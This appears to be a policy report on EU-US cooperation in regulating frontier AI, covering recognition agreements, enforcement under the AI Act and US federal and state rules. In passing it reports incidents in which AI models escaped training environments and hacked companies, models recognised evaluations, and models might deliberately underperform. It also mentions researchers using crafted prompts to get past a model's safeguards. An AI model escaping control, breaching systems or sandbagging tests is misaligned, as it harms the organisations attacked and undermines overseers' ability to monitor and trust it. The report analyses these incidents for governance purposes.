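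Four comparisons within the same agency or sector are stronger evidence than the totals because they hold more factors constant. The FDA failed with medicines inspections in 1998 and succeeded in 2017. Chemicals regulators share test data but do not accept each other's decisions. OSHA rejected European laboratories but adopted international labels. The Coast Guard accepts European certificates for marine equipment, while its agreement on boats went out of date. In the last three pairs, the part that worked relied on a firm international standard. The law, the deadline, the cost of assessment and the shared standard all changed between the FDA's two attempts, so that comparison cannot isolate one cause.

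### Limits of the comparison

Twelve cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. Five of the rows come from a single agreement, with the same negotiators and much the same history, so they are not independent tests. Shared standards and willing regulators also tend to occur together, because officials who spend years writing a standard come to trust one another. Correia de Brito and colleagues regard that trust as essential. If they are right, the shared standard may be partly a sign of trust rather than the cause of success.

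Hindsight is another problem, because it is easier to see what a regulator gained once an agreement has worked. The choice between "largely" and "partly" in the table determines which group the telecoms annex resembles. Correia de Brito and colleagues list nine signs that a sector is ready for an MRA, including a scientific basis for its rules, strong commercial interest and similar regulatory aims. Medical devices would have met most of these in 1998, but the medical devices annex still failed.

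Wiener's criticism of Vogel applies here too. The table includes only cases that governments announced and researchers studied, so it omits sectors that nobody tried to align and most of the quiet cooperation between agencies that never needed a treaty. A random sample would need a full list of barriers and attempts, and none existed when Ahearn wrote in 2009. In 2003, the Commission proposed a joint study of the barriers, but the US government did not support it.

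## What has EU-US cooperation on AI produced so far?

EU-US cooperation on AI has produced a shared list of terms, a voluntary code for companies and some joint test exercises in a wider international network. None of this binds either side, and no regulator is known to have decided anything differently because of it. The US government acted alone in the decision that affected Europeans most, forcing the American company Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

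Any joint oversight would probably fall to two public bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers over companies. It took charge of enforcing the act in August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models for the US government, mostly by agreement with the companies that make them. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency that designated American laboratories under the 1998 MRA.

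| Date | Item | Did it bind anyone? | Did it share test results? | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-2024 | Trade and Technology Council: roadmap, list of terms, dialogue between the two bodies | No | None published | None known |
| 2023 | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | No | No, companies describe their own practices | None known |
| 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | No | Yes, among members | None known |
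| June 2026 | US withdrawal order to Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic | No | It was itself a decision, without European involvement |
| June 2026 | American draft of an AI partnership with the EU | No | No | None known |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | No | None known |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No | Promised | None known |
| 2026 | Canadian and British proposals for a board and a compact | Neither existed by early December | No | No |

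### The Trade and Technology Council, 2021 to 2024

President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set up the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in June 2021. They avoided anything that looked like TTIP. Ministers met six times, from Pittsburgh in September 2021 to Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, while working groups of officials prepared the details. Both sides stated from the start that they would keep their freedom to regulate.

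Most of the council's AI work came from a joint roadmap that officials published in December 2022 on how to evaluate AI systems and manage their risks. They planned to agree on terms, cooperate on international technical standards, build a shared collection of measurement methods and track new risks. At the time, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and NIST was finishing a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The two governments were heading for different kinds of rules, so they tried to agree on how to measure AI systems and their risks.

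The first result was a list of 65 terms with definitions, which experts published in May 2023 and revised in April 2024. This was a sensible place to start, because two laboratories can't compare their findings if they mean different things by the same word. But neither side had to use the definitions in its laws. EU lawmakers stayed close to the OECD's definition of an AI system when they wrote the AI Act.

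At the Leuven meeting, the two sides also announced a dialogue between the AI Office, which the Commission had created only weeks earlier, and the US AI Safety Institute. Their officials held a first technical meeting in Washington that July. The dialogue was the council's most promising result because it connected the people who would test models on each side for the first time. It is not known to have led to a joint evaluation of any model.

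### What outlived the change of administration

The Trade and Technology Council has not met since Leuven in April 2024. Donald Trump did not revive it after returning to office in January 2025, and the trade framework he agreed with the EU that summer dealt with tariffs and product standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That made CAISI an awkward partner for the EU's AI Office, whose job is to apply EU regulation to American companies.

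The testing body survived and kept its place in the international network. The council's documents are still available, but the shared vocabulary has come under strain. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* (Bello, 2026) reports that Washington has been urging its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defined the new term as covering everything the old one did. On 17 October, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that used neither term and referred to "advanced intelligence technologies".

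Bello objects that researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that is smarter than humans in all areas. If the word covers every AI system, governments can no longer use it to mark the point at which a model needs closer checks. This is a small example of the confusion the roadmap was meant to prevent.

### The G7 code of conduct

In October 2023 the G7 countries and the EU, which takes part in G7 meetings, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code came out of talks that Japan had launched as the "Hiroshima process". It lists 11 kinds of action for companies to take, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publishing its limitations and protecting it from theft. In February 2025 the OECD began using a common questionnaire to collect companies' accounts of what they were doing, and it published the first batch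 that April.

The questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies, but each company describes its own practices and nobody checks the answers. A regulator could read the answers for background but could not rely on them as it would on test results, or as the FDA relies on a European inspection report.

The G7's newer commitments are weak. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that digital ministers meeting in Paris in May 2026 acknowledged only "certain risks" from AI, including misuse. The French minister, Le Henanff, conceded that expecting precise action from the United States would be "highly ambitious", and counted Washington's agreement that AI's energy use needed discussion as progress. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* lists secure AI, open AI models, small firms' use of AI and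 children's safety online among the ministers' priorities.

### The international network of AI safety institutes

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint exercise, which tested a Meta model that anyone could download. They examined its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in different languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

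These exercises are the clearest case of public bodies on both sides of the Atlantic belonging to the same testing programme. They were meant to improve testing methods, and members did not have to act on the results. The first model tested was already public, so that exercise did not raise the harder question of whether one government would share what it had learned about an unreleased model.

The testing methods need work. According to Bello, researchers at Fudan University in China found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Since two teams in one country can reach opposite conclusions, a regulator has good reason not to rely on a foreign team's report without knowing how it ran the tests.

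The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Leaders of six countries still backed it in November 2026, writing that it could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. But on 9 November, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that CAISI, the American member, had no head and was moving closer to the White House.

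### June 2026: Europe loses two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export controls, which are rules meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The restrictions applied to foreign governments, companies and individuals (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*), but in practice every user lost access. The concern was national security. Anthropic and its partners say Mythos can search large amounts of code on its own, find unknown security flaws and combine them.

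In answers to parliament that August, Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed that the Dutch government had not been told beforehand, and agreed that European users had lost the models through a purely American decision, with no European say and no appeal. The 1998 MRA at least required a government that pulled an unsafe product from the market to inform the other side within 15 days. The EU and the United States have no such arrangement for AI models.

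European leaders responded by asking for partnership. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Two days later, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, that Europe and the US "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in the audience. She argued that the two sides use each other's technology and have connected financial systems.

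The EU had a practical reason to be careful. It had been negotiating with Anthropic to give Enisa, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and the withdrawal interrupted those talks. A follow-up meeting with Enisa officials was due in San Francisco that same week, but Anthropic did not have permission to provide the model at the time.

Commission officials also went to Washington to discuss the restrictions. The models became available again on 1 July, but it is unclear whether the European talks contributed to this.

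Aerdts told parliament that losing one model would do little harm to Dutch competitiveness because enough other good ones were available, and that weaker models can often find security flaws too. But she accepted that Europe had nothing comparable to Fable or Mythos, and said the Netherlands would work with EU partners and other "middle powers" to secure access to the capabilities it needs. For the Dutch government, then, the episode was mostly about dependence. A shared test result would not have helped users who had no access to the model.

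### The American offer of a partnership

The US government made an offer of its own later that month. American media reported on 25 June that it had sent the EU a draft declaration on an AI partnership, one page long. According to 李, in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a summary in Chinese of those reports, the draft had three aims:

- regulation that favours innovation
- joint research on AI technology and joint exports of it
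- more investment in both directions

None of the aims concerned testing models or sharing safety findings. EU member states' ambassadors heard a briefing on the draft that week, and some worried that the United States would use the partnership to promote its own AI products. The withdrawal of the Anthropic models two weeks earlier had made that worry easier to understand.

On the same day, the Commission confirmed that the EU had joined Pax Silica, an initiative led by the US State Department. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) describes it as an alliance to strengthen economic security across the chip and AI industries, from raw materials to finished products. Sweden and Finland had joined on their own, and the Commission wanted a single European position. France had hesitated. The EU and US can evidently still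 agree quickly on some parts of AI policy, but so far these have been supply chains, where both want to depend less on China.

### September 2026: the call for control

Accidents over the summer shifted the discussion. In July, a group of OpenAI models escaped their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its models had broken into three other organisations in the same month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists similar incidents with models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Uuk notes that the Hugging Face attack was hard for the EU to act on because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

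Norway and Finland then led a joint statement, which leaders published on 21 and 22 September during the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify that countries and companies meet them, and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

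The first list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with von der Leyen. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany and Spain. France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were missing at first. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries on 22 September, and Bello counted 29 by late October.

The signatories mentioned "mandatory" testing in the passage addressed to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory. They asked governments only to coordinate and explore. Most signatories also have little power over the companies that build the leading models, which are mainly American and Chinese. The EU is the exception, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them if they want to sell in Europe.

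On the day most newspapers reported the statement, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He has also called AI's existential risks a "hoax".

Trump objects to other people's control more than to control itself. The German Marshall Fund points out that his administration reviews models before release, under a scheme it calls voluntary, while rejecting calls to slow development. An American official could therefore know a lot about a new model's dangers but have no arrangement for telling the EU's AI Office.

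Virkkunen promised soon afterwards to keep seeking an international agreement. She told a conference that regulation could support innovation by building trust, and called for national AI safety bodies to work together more closely. But the EU's position was weak at home. Axel Voss, a German MEP and ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that the Commission had not decided whether to tighten its rules, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow. That cost gives the EU a reason to want a global agreement, but the Commission's indecision may also make the other side doubt how much the EU would do without one.

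### November 2026: the Paris Call and the American midterms

On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed another declaration, the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and risk assessments.

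The repository closely resembles the collection of measurement methods in the 2022 roadmap, but the plan no longer includes the US government or the Commission, which did not sign on the day. According to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026), the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

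American companies were nonetheless willing to promise European and Canadian leaders what their own government would not. These promises may have practical value, since the companies hold the models and most of the test results. But a company can withdraw a promise as easily as it made it, and in June Anthropic had no choice when the US government told it to cut off foreign users.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact, believing that a weaker Trump would make one more likely. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises the report, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the Commission was working through the G7, the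 G20 and the UN.

Congress cannot negotiate for the president, and Trump will be in office until January 2029, but Congress can still help cooperation by passing laws. For example, the FDA could share full inspection reports with European regulators only after Congress changed the law in 2012. A law requiring an American agency to cooperate with foreign testers would help the AI Office more than another joint statement, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

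Meanwhile, in November, the Commission directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could change a decision, because the AI Office can follow up with evaluations, fines or an order to take a model off the market. But they would come from the developers, and an American agency that had examined the same incidents would have no duty to confirm or correct them.

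### Proposals for new international bodies

Canada wants a "technology stability" board, an idea its prime minister, Mark Carney, raised with other leaders before the UN meeting. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its decisions are not legally binding. Members agree on standards for banks, apply them through their own regulators and review one another's progress. A technology board built the same way could set common tests while each government kept the final decision on a model.

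The plan is at an early stage. The Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to its work at home. On 3 December he told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). In Europe, three research and advocacy groups have asked EU leaders to support the board. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament signed their letter.

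Bello argues that Canada and the EU should act without waiting for others. They should use their Montreal summit to demand to see the models that companies use internally, whether or not the companies later release them. These often include the most capable systems, which tests of public models would miss. Canada and the EU could make this demand quickly, but American companies and the US government would have to agree to it.

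British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November his office announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, which were both missing from the September statement and the Paris Call. But it decides by consensus, so the American government could block or weaken a compact that it disliked. The United States will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it the main say over that group's AI agenda.

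## How close are EU and US rules for frontier AI, and what could each side recognise?

EU rules for frontier AI are closer to the laws of California and New York than to anything in US federal law. The EU and both states require the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Congress has passed no comparable statute, and the federal government relies on voluntary access to new models and on export controls. Each side could most easily use the other's incident reports. Test results would be harder to use because evaluators have not agreed on methods. Neither side licenses evaluators or approves releases of frontier models, so there are no licences or approvals to recognise yet.

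### What the EU requires

The AI Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

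The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

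Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a framework setting out how much risk it will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and ten for a death.

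Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it meets the act's duties.

### How the Commission has enforced the rules

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, as LaCasse reported for the privacy association IAPP. Anthropic was harder to deal with, according to The Decoder.

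Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and take a model off the market. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the act's most severe tool and notes that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised it publicly in September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

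The Commission first used its powers in late August. It sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

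OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July breaches before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted in a news report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange group. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The office sent both companies follow-up questions in November.

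Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These cases will test how far the act reaches. Both companies' breaches happened during tests, which the act generally exempts before a model's release. Lawyers therefore questioned in October whether the act applied (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape probably does not count as such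 testing. If the narrow reading of the act prevails, the Commission will have little say over what happens inside a laboratory before a model goes on sale.

The AI Office also has to take much of what companies tell it on trust. Three research and advocacy groups argued in their November letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

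### What the United States requires

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what tests, if any, a model has to pass.

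CAISI's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot force a company to provide a model or fine it for refusing. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

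In the US, binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is almost identical, and seven other states have similar bills. Democrats proposed four of the nine measures and Republicans another four, which suggests that the idea can survive a change in the party in power.

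### Will federal law override the states?

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that some state rules must give way to federal ones. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Many legal experts agree that only Congress does, according to the German Marshall Fund.

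The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It followed a nearly 300-page draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Under the new bill, large developers would publish a safety framework, report incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to checks by independent verification organisations. A new under secretary at the department would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

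The bill as introduced would block new state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that states could keep stricter laws. The technology industry wants a single rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That would give the AI Office one set of American rules to compare with its own, which might make recognition easier even if the rules were weaker. Under a federal minimum, the office would still have to compare several sets of rules.

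The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The duties compared

| Duty | EU: AI Act and code of practice | US federal government | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or Commission decision | The most capable models, by voluntary arrangement | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
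| Safety framework | Yes, under the code | No | Yes, and developers must publish it |
| Evaluation | Yes | Voluntary tests by CAISI | Developers summarise their own risk assessments |
| Outside evaluators | Normally, under the code | No | Developers disclose whether they used any |
| Incident reports | Yes, with first deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the code | No | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
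| Security of the model | Yes | No general duty | The framework must cover it |
| Government access before release | Report on the model, under the code | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No |
| Risks from internal use | Disputed | No | California requires regular summaries |
| Power to stop a model | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Export controls | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific to AI safety | $1 million per violation in California |

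The state laws come closest to the EU's on frameworks and incident reports. California's law is clearer than the AI Act on internal use, because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. State and EU laws differ most on enforcement. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

### Incident reports and safety frameworks

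Incident reports are the easiest thing to share because the regulator receiving them can still draw its own conclusions. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. The FDA and the EU needed a similar arrangement before they could exchange full factory inspection reports.

California's law contains a form of recognition. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a company that follows those rules then meets the state's reporting requirement. Congress has not created such rules, and the clause does not cover foreign ones, but EU or US lawmakers could copy the idea.

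The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and nobody gets hurt. A company that signed the EU code would probably have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A European regulator who relied on California's reports could therefore miss a breach like the one in July.

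The German Marshall Fund suggests that the AI Office work with California's emergency office and the oversight office that New York is creating in its financial regulator. It advises Europeans to talk about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of "AI safety", a term that has become politically contentious in Washington. A US state cannot sign a treaty with the EU, but its officials can exchange information informally. Companies could also send each report to both sides.

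Safety frameworks are also easy to share, since California's law makes large developers publish theirs. A company can write one document for both sides, because both sets of rules call for a description of the risks, the safeguards and the security measures. This would save some paperwork. But California does not approve frameworks, so if the AI Office accepted one because a company had filed it there, the Office would still be relying on the company's own claim that the framework was adequate.

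### Evaluators and release decisions

The 1998 MRA depended on governments designating laboratories, but no government designates evaluators of frontier models. The AI Act lets foreign conformity assessment bodies do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. That provision applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software, but not to general-purpose models, for which the code leaves companies to choose qualified outside evaluators.

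The FRONTIER Act would change this on the American side by creating licensed evaluators that the AI Office could consider accepting. According to IAPP, the June draft would have had states license the evaluators, required audits twice a year and protected the evaluators from some lawsuits. European regulators might reasonably ask whether an evaluator with that protection would be careful enough. For now, a treaty on evaluators would add little because the code does not require a European evaluator. An American one can already test a model for EU purposes, much as American laboratories worked under contract for notified bodies before 1998.

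A release decision is the hardest thing to recognise, because neither side approves a frontier model before sale in the way the FDA approves a medicine. In the EU, a developer reports on its model and can then sell it, and the Commission can intervene later. In the United States, a voluntary framework lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days, but does not lead to a licence. After such a review, the AI Office would know only that the US government had not objected. American officials may also have looked mainly at national security, so the AI Office would learn little about the risk of the model manipulating European users.

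The American ban in June affected Europeans without the EU's agreement, whereas an EU order to withdraw a model would apply only to the EU market.

### Are AI evaluations stable enough to accept abroad?

For most purposes, AI evaluations are not yet stable enough for a foreign regulator to accept without checking them. In a car crash test, the regulator specifies the speed, the barrier and the dummy, so another laboratory can repeat the test and expect a similar result. AI evaluators have no such agreed methods. A model's score on a hacking task can depend on the prompt, the tools it has, how many attempts it gets and whether the developer has switched off its safeguards. The two Chinese teams that disagreed about whether the same models could copy themselves show how much such differences can change the result.

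A model's failure in a test is especially hard to interpret. If it doesn't build a working cyberattack, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have prompted it in the right way. A success is firmer evidence. When an American team shows that a model can break into a well-protected test server, a European team can rerun the attack to confirm the result. Regulators could therefore start by accepting each other's findings that a model is dangerous, long before they accept findings that it is safe.

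A sound test result can still lead to a poor decision. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the June export controls followed a demonstration by researchers that carefully written prompts could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the researchers' finding was real but did not distinguish Fable from the other models tested. The EU could have accepted the finding and still rejected the export controls.

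Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because good behaviour under test may not carry over to real use. It matters less for tests of ability, although a model could deliberately underperform.

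A regulator also needs to know that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before it re-released the model on 1 July, so test results from June no longer fully described it. Companies can also offer different versions in different places. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. A usable test report would have to identify the exact version and its safeguards, and someone would have to check that neither had changed.

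### The capacity of CAISI and the AI Office

Europeans cannot rely on American test reports that they never see. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two directors had also left that year, the first within days of taking the job in April and the second, Chris Fall, in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in. The government had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

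CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could change or bury its findings, while others expect closer ties to bring CAISI influence and perhaps money. Either way, the AI Office would find it harder to tell whether a CAISI report reflected only the test results. The 2017 medicines annex addressed a similar worry by including safeguards against conflicts of interest among its seven criteria for trusting an inspectorate.

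The AI Office has more staff and clearer powers. It employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists, administrators and technology specialists, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. Only one of its six units is named for AI safety, and the others cover subjects such as robotics and health, so the number of people who can test a frontier model is probably much smaller. The office is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe, so Americans could ask whether it would judge a European developer as strictly as an American one.

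Neither body has the staff or money to spare for checking a foreign authority. Assessing a single AI testing body would be a smaller job than the FDA's assessment of 15 European drug inspectorates, but the FDA knew what a good factory inspection looked like, and it is less clear what good AI testing looks like.

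## Does the trade record carry over to frontier AI, and which forms of cooperation does it favour?

The trade record partly carries over to frontier AI. The EU and the United States have no shared method for testing AI models, and American officials have no clear legal power to share their full test reports with Europeans. No arrangement in the trade record has lasted without both. AI also changes much faster than drugs or cars, so a trial period of several years, like those of 1998, would make little sense. The trade cases give most support to sharing incident reports and testing models together, and least to accepting each other's evaluators.

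### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

In all the trade arrangements that work, the two sides largely shared a standard, the regulators who relied on foreign work gained something from doing so, and no legal obstacle remained.

Frontier AI does not yet have a shared standard because evaluators have not agreed on test methods. The long exchange of chemical test data shows that a shared standard matters more for cooperation than how similar the laws are.

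Both regulators would gain something, though not equally. The AI Office would learn about American models that CAISI may have seen before release. CAISI could use information that the AI Office obtains through legal powers CAISI lacks. But CAISI has been told to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so its leaders might see helping a European enforcer as a drawback.

Only the EU meets the legal condition. The AI Act already provides for confidential exchanges with foreign regulators, but no American law clearly lets CAISI share companies' secrets with them.

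Other conditions look better. Each side could still make its own final decision on a model, as regulators did in the arrangements that lasted. Strong public opposition seems less likely than it was for TTIP, because the groups that fought TTIP feared weaker rules, whereas an agreement on testing would add checks. The EU and US have also not yet tied AI testing to a package of other sectors.

### Few developers, shared harm and young rules

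Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an agreement would be easier to run than one on medicines, which are made in many factories. But this also removes one reason for an agreement, since a well-staffed regulator could test every frontier model itself. Regulators would gain from an agreement mainly by learning earlier what others had found.

AI can also do harm across borders before a company sells it. The FDA can protect Americans from a bad medicine by keeping it out of the country, but the AI Office could not have protected Europeans that way from the models that broke out during training and testing in July. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders as saying that capable AI systems attacked European computer systems this year. Europeans therefore have a stake in how American laboratories test models that may never go on sale in Europe. Virkkunen, the Commission's digital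 chief, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

AI rules are also new. When TTIP began, car regulators had used separate crash tests for decades, and chemicals regulators had each built a system they wanted other countries to copy. AI evaluators have much less to give up, and Congress has not yet written a federal law on frontier AI. It could still adopt the EU's definition of a serious incident, or the EU could adopt an American one. But new rules also change often, and the 1998 annex on boats stopped working when one side changed its law.

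### Secrecy, American dominance and the contest with China

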